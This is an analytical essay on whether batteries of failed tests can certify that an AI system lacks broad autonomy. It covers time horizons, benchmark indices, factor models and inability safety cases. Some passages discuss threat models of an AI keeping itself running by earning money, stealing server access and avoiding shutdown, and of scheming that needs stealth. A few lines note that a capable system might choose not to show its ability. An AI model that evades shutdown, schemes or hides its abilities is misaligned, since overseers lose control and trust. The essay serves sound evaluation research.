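# Can finite test batteries certify that a general-purpose AI system lacks broad autonomy?

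## What it would mean to certify that a system lacks broad autonomy

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI systems as those that can do many different kinds of task. The same system may write software, summarise a contract and plan a laboratory experiment. Before a developer releases one, its own staff, and sometimes outside auditors or a government institute, test what it can do. Among other things, they test for broad autonomy, the ability to complete long tasks in many domains, including unfamiliar ones, with little or no human help. Testers sometimes want to state that a system lacks this ability, and their usual evidence is a low score on a test battery. A test battery is a fixed, finite set of tests, usually covering several domains, that the system attempts under stated conditions. AI evaluation researchers disagree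 about whether a low score is enough to support the statement.

The answer matters because people have acted on low scores. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, for a couple of years AI companies justified releasing their models by arguing that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told the outlet that the companies implicitly relied on low test scores, reasoning that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone create a bioweapon. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

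Developers have also built this reasoning into policy. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) places it at the point where a capability becomes dangerous. A developer can release a model with lighter safeguards if it tests below the threshold, but may have to add more if the tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards a model needs can therefore depend on whether testers ruled out a capability or merely failed to find it. The same issue has come up with autonomy. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a model carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but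 judged the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate to establish this.

### What a score measures

A benchmark is a standardised test set with a scoring rule, and several benchmarks make up a battery. On long tasks, testers wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. They also try to get the system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, a process called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such routine. Staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set of tasks, run the system six independent times on each task in a larger test set, within a limit on time and computing, and then check the runs for cheating. The score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and the testers' effort. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model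 Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, adds that the user's expertise also affects performance substantially.

Testers often can't run the task they care about because it is too dangerous or too long, so they use a proxy task, one they can run in its place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example. Testers can't have an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. For autonomy, the proxy is usually a shorter task. How good a proxy is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure.

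A battery of this sort is meant to measure capability, or what a system can do, rather than inclination, or what it tends to do when left to itself. CSIS points out that either can be present without the other. A model may obediently help a malicious user, or disobey rules in an attempt to be helpful. A certificate that a system lacks broad autonomy is a claim about capability, so evidence that the system behaves well doesn't directly support it. Test scores don't separate the two perfectly, though, because a system that has the ability but isn't inclined to show it would also score low.

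The arguments that follow rely mostly on the remaining distinction, between lower and upper bounds on ability. A lower bound is a claim that a system can do at least this much, and an upper bound is a claim that it can do no more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a completed task as conclusive evidence for a lower bound, but they are careful about generalizing from it. A system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real work doesn't come from the set. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise models dangerous-capability testing as a way of estimating a lower bound. To certify that a system lacks broad autonomy is to assert an upper bound. A failed task is weaker evidence for that, because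 the system might have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or another attempt.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that systems score so high that the tests no longer separate them or bound their ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on METR software tasks that would take a human expert about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval around that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The same model had saturated most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A developer whose tests are saturated has no low scores to cite as evidence of inability. An inability certificate is therefore realistic mainly for weaker models, for kinds of work that strong models still do badly, and for thresholds set well above what current tests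 require.

### The parts of broad autonomy

There is no settled vocabulary for describing autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even "agent", the usual word for an AI system that acts in pursuit of a goal, lacks a standard definition, so researchers apply it to systems with quite different abilities. For a certificate, it helps to split broad autonomy into task length, range of domains, independence from human help, and ability to cope with unfamiliar situations.

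Length has the best-developed measure. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They time human experts on each task, then fit a curve in which the log-odds of the system's success change in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time *t*:

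log-odds of success = *a* − *b* log *t*

The 50% time horizon is the point where the log-odds are zero, or log *t* = *a*/*b*. The straight-line relation between the log-odds and log *t* is an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step in difficulty for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

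METR explains that a two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can act alone. Systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A series of short tasks also does not count as a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system is a long task when each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier work.

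The range of tasks a system can do is a separate matter. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Independence is harder to pin down because it depends partly on the developer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and argues that developers can vary this without changing the underlying model. A product that asks permission at every step may be able to continue without it, so an auditor who wants to know what the system can do would need to test it with those requests removed.

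Lassiter and Bent's scheme separates autonomy from learning and adapting to the unfamiliar, and some evidence supports this separation. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence.

A system can be high on autonomy and low on generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including autonomy (acting without external direction) and generality (working across domains). It gives a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, because the car drives without human control but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the early chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality.

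Recent systems are uneven within a single line of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports measurements from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. METR updated its time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at work that a computer can check but were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. That exercise is a small example of open-ended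 evaluation, which means assessment on long, loosely specified work whose result somebody must judge because there is no answer key.

"Lacks broad autonomy" is therefore a weaker statement than it sounds, because it is true of any system that falls short on even one of the four parts. A system that could run a month-long hacking campaign unaided, but do nothing else, would lack *broad* autonomy, so the certificate would be accurate but not very reassuring. An auditor should at least say which part is missing.

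### Six hundred failures, and three ways to report them

A hypothetical test battery has 600 tasks, 50 in each of 12 domains such as software engineering and accounting. Each task would take a human expert about a working week. The system attempts each task once, with a single scaffold, a fixed computing budget and no human help, and completes none.

This battery is generous by current standards. The METR data that Fithian reanalysed covered 228 tasks, and before the November 2026 update added much longer ones, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Timing one expert once on each of the 600 tasks would take roughly twelve years of working time. The example deliberately favours the certifier, so that any remaining doubts can't be attributed to a shortage of tests. Its one initial weakness is that pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to a system that nearly finished every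 task and to one that made no progress. Partly for this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends scoring milestones within a task, so that evaluators can see gradual improvement.

The 600 results are audit evidence, which is information that an independent auditor uses as the basis for a signed conclusion. The auditor might sign any of at least three conclusions. To distinguish them, let *p*(*t*, *c*) be the chance that the system completes task *t* under conditions *c*, which include the prompts, tools, scaffold, computing budget and any further training. Let *c*₀ be the conditions that the testers used.

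- The rate claim: the system rarely succeeds on tasks like those tested. The average of *p*(*t*, *c*₀) over such tasks is small.
- The class claim: the system fails on every task of a stated kind, for instance every week-long task in the 12 domains. *p*(*t*, *c*₀) is practically zero for each *t* of that kind.
- The ceiling claim: the system could not succeed however anyone used it. *p*(*t*, *c*) is practically zero for each *t* of that kind and for every *c* that anyone could arrange.

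The gap between the rate claim and the class claim is wider than it may look, because an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR gives figures for a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A low average could hide similar differences. A success rate of 1% might mean that the system has a slight chance at every task, or that it completes one task in a hundred every time, and someone worried about harm would want to know which task that is. Even an unbroken run of failures is compatible with a small success rate, though we can calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

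The claims also differ in what evidence would refute them. One success in the next thousand attempts would refute the class claim but not the rate claim. A much wider range of evidence could refute the ceiling claim. For example, an outsider could refute it a year after the auditor signed off, using a better scaffold and tools that did not exist at the time of the test.

It is by far the strongest of the three and close to what an inability argument needs, because the harm would come from whoever got the most out of the system. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such an argument depends on the premise that if a model doesn't demonstrate a capability in evaluations, it likely cannot cause harm using that capability. In the notation above, this is a step from *c*₀ to every *c*.

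The public would also probably take the certificate to mean the ceiling claim. If an inspector certifies that a van cannot exceed 90 kilometres an hour, people take this as a fact about the van, whoever is driving. They would likely read "this system lacks broad autonomy" the same way, and newspapers would probably leave out the scaffold, the budget and the single attempt per task. An auditor who meant only the rate claim would then have signed a true statement that most readers misunderstood.

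There are roughly four views on how strongly the 600 failures suggest that the system lacks broad autonomy. Some argue that abilities in different domains are correlated, so a system that fails in all 12 is very likely weak in general, including at work nobody tested. Others think failed tests can rule out autonomy well enough to act on, provided that the testers picked tasks easier than the dangerous ones, tried hard to make the system succeed and left a margin for what they missed. Sceptics, including Barnett and Thiergart, hold that tests show only what a system can do, and that no number of failures can establish an upper bound on its abilities. Still others object to using a fixed battery, and would rather give the system long, open-ended work and have people judge the results.

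## The case that a broad battery measures general ability

If AI systems that do well in one domain reliably do well in others, testers don't need to cover every domain. They can sample some, estimate a system's overall ability, and predict how it would do on tests it hasn't taken.

Psychologists have argued this way about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks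 in different categories.

A rough calculation shows what breadth buys. Suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and treat *r* as an ordinary correlation. The average of *k* tests then accounts for this share of the variation in scores on a new test:

share = *k r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = 0.68, one test accounts for 46% of the variation in scores on a new test, 12 tests for 65%, and an unlimited number for 68%. Most of the benefit of adding domains comes from the first dozen, which supports the view that a finite battery can be enough. But about a third of the variation remains unexplained however many domains the testers add. The calculation also assumes that the new test is as closely related to the old ones as they are to each other, and much of the disagreement is about whether this holds for long, independent work.

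### Profiles over cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose range and level of cognitive skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They divided each domain into narrower abilities and specified tasks for those, adapting many from tests for people. Each domain is worth 10 points, for a maximum score of 100. General knowledge, for instance, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 points each.

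Their results for two OpenAI models were as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
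| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old by now, but the table shows why a total score is a poor basis for certification. GPT-5's total is more than double GPT-4's, yet both models score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system with five or six points in every domain would have about the same total as GPT-5 but quite different weaknesses.

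The total also depends on weights that the psychological theory doesn't determine. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but keeps five domains and gives half of the weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with full marks in the four cognitive domains and no body would score 50% on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, so lacking a body doesn't lower a system's score on their scale.

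A more basic problem for an autonomy certificate is that, outside the test, a system can sometimes use one ability to compensate for the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test abilities one at a time to prevent this. A model that can't store memories might keep notes in a file, or the scaffold might keep them for it, so a zero for memory storage is only weak evidence that the whole system couldn't do a month's work.

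*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, notes that this one excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. The review also treats the uneven profile as grounds for refusing to certify that these systems match an educated adult. That seems right, since a system that lacks one domain doesn't match an adult across all ten. But a system can fall short of AGI on this definition and still work alone for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

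### One index for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index derives its scale from benchmark results rather than from human psychology. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method therefore compares models that may have few tests in common by linking them through overlapping models and benchmarks.

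The underlying idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* (*C* − *D*)))

In the original setting, the test item is a single question, and the left-hand side is the chance of a correct answer. The expected score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly it changes on either side of that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, because the formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, and stretching the scale changes nothing. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet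 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose a new model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%. The log-odds of 0.39 are about −0.45, and dividing by 0.08 puts the model 5.6 points below the benchmark's difficulty, at an ability of about 140. For ARC-AGI, which the model hasn't taken, the formula then predicts a score of 1 / (1 + exp(0.21 × 5.6)), or about 24%. In practice, Epoch AI wouldn't estimate an ability from one benchmark.

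For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues report that the fitted curve accounts for an average of 71% of the variation (*R*² = 0.71). For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average is 81%. The curve was fitted to these same scores, so the figures mainly show that one number summarizes the data well.

A comparison with METR's time horizons is more informative, because the index doesn't use time horizons as an input. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measurements, and kept the rest for validation. They report an *R*² of 0.85. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, predicted time horizons worse than a constant guess would have, even though most of METR's tasks are also technical work on computers. If this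 result is reliable, it strongly supports breadth, since a mixture of loosely related tests predicted time horizons better than one closely related test. However, the samples are small. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, reached 0.97 on roughly ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that it is easy to get such a high figure with so few models.

An auditor could not place a system on this index using the 600 failures alone. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Some such rule is necessary because, under the formula, a score of zero fits any sufficiently low ability. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. A certifier who relies on correlation should therefore want easier tasks in the battery too. Passes on those tasks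 would locate the system on the scale, and the certifier could then estimate its distance from the week-long tasks.

Even then, the estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, and the upper end is about three points above the estimate for many recent models and 14 points above it for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points would be about a sevenfold difference in task length. People usually quote the estimate itself, but an auditor claiming that a model can't do something needs the upper end of the interval.

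### Rating tasks by their demands

A system's place on Epoch's index depends on how other models did on the same benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the test questions themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or modelling other people's beliefs. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above. They had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, after checking its ratings against the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

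To measure a system, they run it on these questions and analyze one demand at a time. For each level of that demand, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure probably has something to do with that demand. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rate at each level. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 for natural-science knowledge, so it would answer about half of the questions at that level correctly.

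The result is a profile that an auditor can compare with the profile of a task. In an example from the paper, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability (2.25) is higher than the task's average demand (1.25), but the system will probably fail because the second demand is two levels above its second ability. Comparing profiles therefore largely answers the objection that averages hide weak and strong domains.

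Zhou and colleagues also provide the most direct test of whether a battery predicts performance on tests outside it. For each of 15 language models, they trained a small statistical predictor to estimate from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks.

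A figure of 0.75 is well above chance and better than the two alternatives tested, though the predictor still ranks the failure above the success one time in four. That may be good enough for choosing which model to use for a job, but it's far from ruling out success on an unfamiliar kind of task. On withheld benchmarks, the predictor's score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Reasoning models were the newest kind in the study, so the method lost the most accuracy on the systems an auditor would have cared about most.

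### Why scores rise and fall together

Prediction from one test to another is safer if we know why the scores are related. Researchers usually approach this with a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few abilities that nobody observes directly:

**x** = **L f** + **e**

Here **x** is the list of a model's test scores, **f** is the shorter list of its underlying abilities, and **L** contains the loadings, which express how much each test depends on each ability. **e** is the effect of anything specific to a single test, such as confusing wording. With one ability and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests that each load 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.64.

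Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found the same average correlation, 0.64, among 19 sets of puzzles on which 4,395 openly available models had been scored. A standard latent factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a proxy for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. The factor did track size, with an *R*² of 0.47. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

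Kearns then built a model in which size influences the underlying abilities and scores follow a logistic curve. Instead of one dominant factor, it produced three sizeable ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was illusory. This may go too far. A version with the logistic curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to result mostly from the choice of curve. All three factors also still rise with size.

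Other researchers disagree about the number of factors too. Kearns describes one earlier study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found a dominant general factor among 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the same conflict as a sign that methods built for stable human populations don't transfer easily to AI. An auditor shouldn't rely heavily on the claim that there is exactly one general ability.

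Kearns also tested whether scores from weaker performers could predict those of stronger ones, a problem similar to an auditor's. For each puzzle set in turn, Kearns estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18 sets, learned how those abilities related to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for an existing method, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predicting from size alone was much worse, with an error of 3.56. Every method did worse on the top scores than on those it had learned from, and on two of the puzzle sets the new model's error was more than four times its average.

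Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks move together, and either would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

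The difference matters a lot for a certificate, though. In the deep world, a system that fails in 12 domains lacks something it would need in a thirteenth, but in the contingent world it may fail only because its developer didn't train it for those 12. A company could train a model heavily for one kind of long, unsupervised work and neglect the rest, and no one could tell from past correlations. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own domain. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, but that raises the index, so it is less of a worry when the claim is that a system can't do something.

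There is some evidence for the contingent world among leading models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's models do better at software than their scores on a general index would predict. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software benchmarks alone GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. These small departures from a strong common trend show that developers can shift the balance between domains, but not that general ability is an illusion.

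The published correlations probably also overstate how well the pattern would hold for a new system. Epoch AI notes that the models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. An auditor usually has to compare a new model with its contemporaries, and the tests are likely to agree less on how those models rank.

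### Sustained work and untested difficulty

Autonomy may be one of the things that a general index captures least well. In Epoch AI's analysis of its benchmark data, the main component explained about half of the variation and had positive weights on every benchmark. A second, much smaller component was borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and its negative weights were on vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. The evidence is thin, but this component is the clearest departure from general ability that Epoch AI found, and it roughly tracks what an autonomy auditor cares about.

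Most benchmark questions are also short, and small differences in reliability hardly show on them. Suppose one system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Both would look nearly perfect on single-step questions. On a 500-step job where any mistake means failure, the first would succeed about 0.7% of the time and the second about 61%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real systems can notice and repair mistakes, but short questions rarely test that skill.

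Zhou and colleagues rate each question's volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, and class it as extraneous. They reason that ten easy additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, but require no more mathematical ability. This makes sense for their purpose but not for certifying that a system lacks broad autonomy, because keeping errors from accumulating is a large part of the ability to do long autonomous work. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their battery includes few tests of agent-like work.

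The match between the index and time horizons partly answers this objection, because scores on mostly short tests tracked the length of task that models could complete. But this relation was found on METR's mainly technical tasks, when the best models had time horizons of a few hours. Applying it to a month of work in an unfamiliar field means extrapolating in both task length and subject matter.

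Predicting scores on harder tests is risky even with the formula. Suppose a model scores 1% on ARC-AGI, and an auditor wants to predict its score on a much harder test, with a difficulty of 160. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the model's ability is about 123.5, or 22 points below the benchmark's difficulty. If the harder test also has a slope of 0.21, the expected score is about 1 in 2,000. If it has WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the expected score is about 1 in 20. Most people would call only the first score practically zero, and testers can't estimate the harder test's slope well until some models begin to pass it.

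The difficulty of the hardest tests is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Overestimating it would make a model look further from success than it is.

Zhou and colleagues had to make an assumption at the same point. Their best models still had success rates well above zero at level 5, the hardest in the battery, so the data didn't show at what level success would fall to zero. To fit the curves, they added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. This assumption largely determines the upper part of a strong model's curve. It matters little for a weak model such as Babbage-002, which answered only 10% of the questions correctly, because its success rate is already low within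 the tested range.

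## The case that failed tests can rule out autonomy

A general ability score is least reliable for predicting performance on long jobs unlike anything in the battery, which are the jobs an autonomy auditor most needs to predict. Defenders of inability arguments try to avoid relying on that prediction. They identify something a system would need to do the dangerous job and test for it. If the system fails, they conclude that it can't do the job either, without measuring its overall ability or running the job itself.

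The usual form of the argument comes from *Safety Cases*, in which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument would show that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk, while a control argument would show that the robber is in jail, and so would depend on restrictions imposed by someone else.

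Clymer and colleagues require that a system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer published it for anyone to download and modify. This standard is close to the ceiling claim. They think tests can provide strong evidence that weak systems meet it, but they expect the argument to stop working as AI improves. For example, a system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work could probably also earn enough on the internet to keep itself running.

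### The UK template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template with roughly six steps for arguments of this kind and applies it to cyberattacks. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI published it in November 2024.

1. Identify the risk. The developer starts from the claim it wants to support, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
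2. List the ways the harm could come about. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of cybersecurity uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. The developer tests at least the easiest routes, on the grounds that a system that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones.
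3. Find the capability that each route needs. Here, the model would have to raise this attacker to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience.
4. Build proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Ideally, testers would set the pass mark by measuring how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search to help them.
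5. Elicit strongly. Against sophisticated attackers, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort achieves little. An independent reviewer then checks the records.
6. Conclude that the capability is absent. If the model stays below the pass mark in every test format, the developer concludes that it can't give the attacker the necessary help.

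The second step only works for known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and on a plan for taking the model offline, so they don't claim that tests alone can rule out every cyber risk.

They also leave AI systems that act on their own to future research. The template is harder to apply to such systems because it assumes that testers can tell which routes are easiest. In 2025, METR observed that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A system with abilities this uneven could fail at the route its testers thought easiest and succeed at one they thought too hard to be worth testing.

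### Necessary steps

The argument is strongest when the job can't be done without the missing capability. If month-long independent work requires keeping track of a plan, and a system loses track within a day, the month-long test is unnecessary. The 600 failures could support a similar inference if every month-long job in a domain contains a week-long part at least as hard as the tested tasks, because a system that can't do that part can't complete the job.

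METR used this reasoning to assess whether AI agents could soon make AI researchers ten times as productive. If people have to review, correct and understand an agent's code, and this takes a fraction *f* of the time they would have needed to write it, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*f*. METR estimated that *f* is above a tenth in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need agents reliable enough to work almost without review. It expected agents to fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks over the following six months, and concluded that they were unlikely to become that reliable.

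Often, though, there is more than one way to cause the same harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by a company that tests AI systems for security risks, explains that several combinations of capabilities can usually make a threat possible, and that a system needs only one of them. Suppose that an AI system could keep itself running on the internet in either of two ways:

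(earn money **and** rent servers **and** avoid shutdown) **or** (break into servers **and** avoid shutdown)

A system that can't earn money can still turn to theft, but both routes require avoiding shutdown, so that is the capability to test. One proxy task that Clymer and colleagues suggest for this threat is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Failing this task would be some evidence that a system can't earn money, but little evidence that it can't steal.

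Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, so it was enough to show that the model lacked one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for severe harms that had required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These accidents show that ordinary checks can let through a single very damaging change, which makes it doubtful that exceptional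 stealth is necessary, though they don't show that an AI system could cause such harm on purpose.

### Premises and conclusion

Written out, the argument has five premises, and the battery directly supports only one of them.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Every realistic route to the harm requires capability *C*. | Judgement about who might cause the harm and how |
| 2. A system with *C* would pass the proxy tasks under the testers' conditions. | Mostly judgement, though trials with people can help |
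| 3. The system did not pass the proxy tasks. | The battery |
| 4. Nobody else could get much more out of the system than the testers did. | Records of the testers' efforts, plus judgement |
| 5. New tools and further training will not close the remaining gap before the certificate expires. | Forecasts |
| **Conclusion:** Nobody can use the system to cause the harm before the certificate expires. | Follows if all five hold |

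The conclusion follows because anyone who caused the harm with the system would have to get *C* out of it. If neither outsiders nor later improvements could add much, the system must already have had *C*, or very nearly, when the testers examined it. It would then have passed the tests, but it failed them. Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests can't establish upper bounds applies mainly to the fourth premise.

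Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their argument are assumptions. For instance, they offer no evidence that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. They also treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that future versions could assign probabilities, which would make the conclusion look less certain. An auditor who was completely sure of the test results and 90% sure of each of the other four premises would be only 66% sure that all of them held, assuming the doubts were independent. If one premise failed, the argument would no longer show that the system is harmless, though it might still be.

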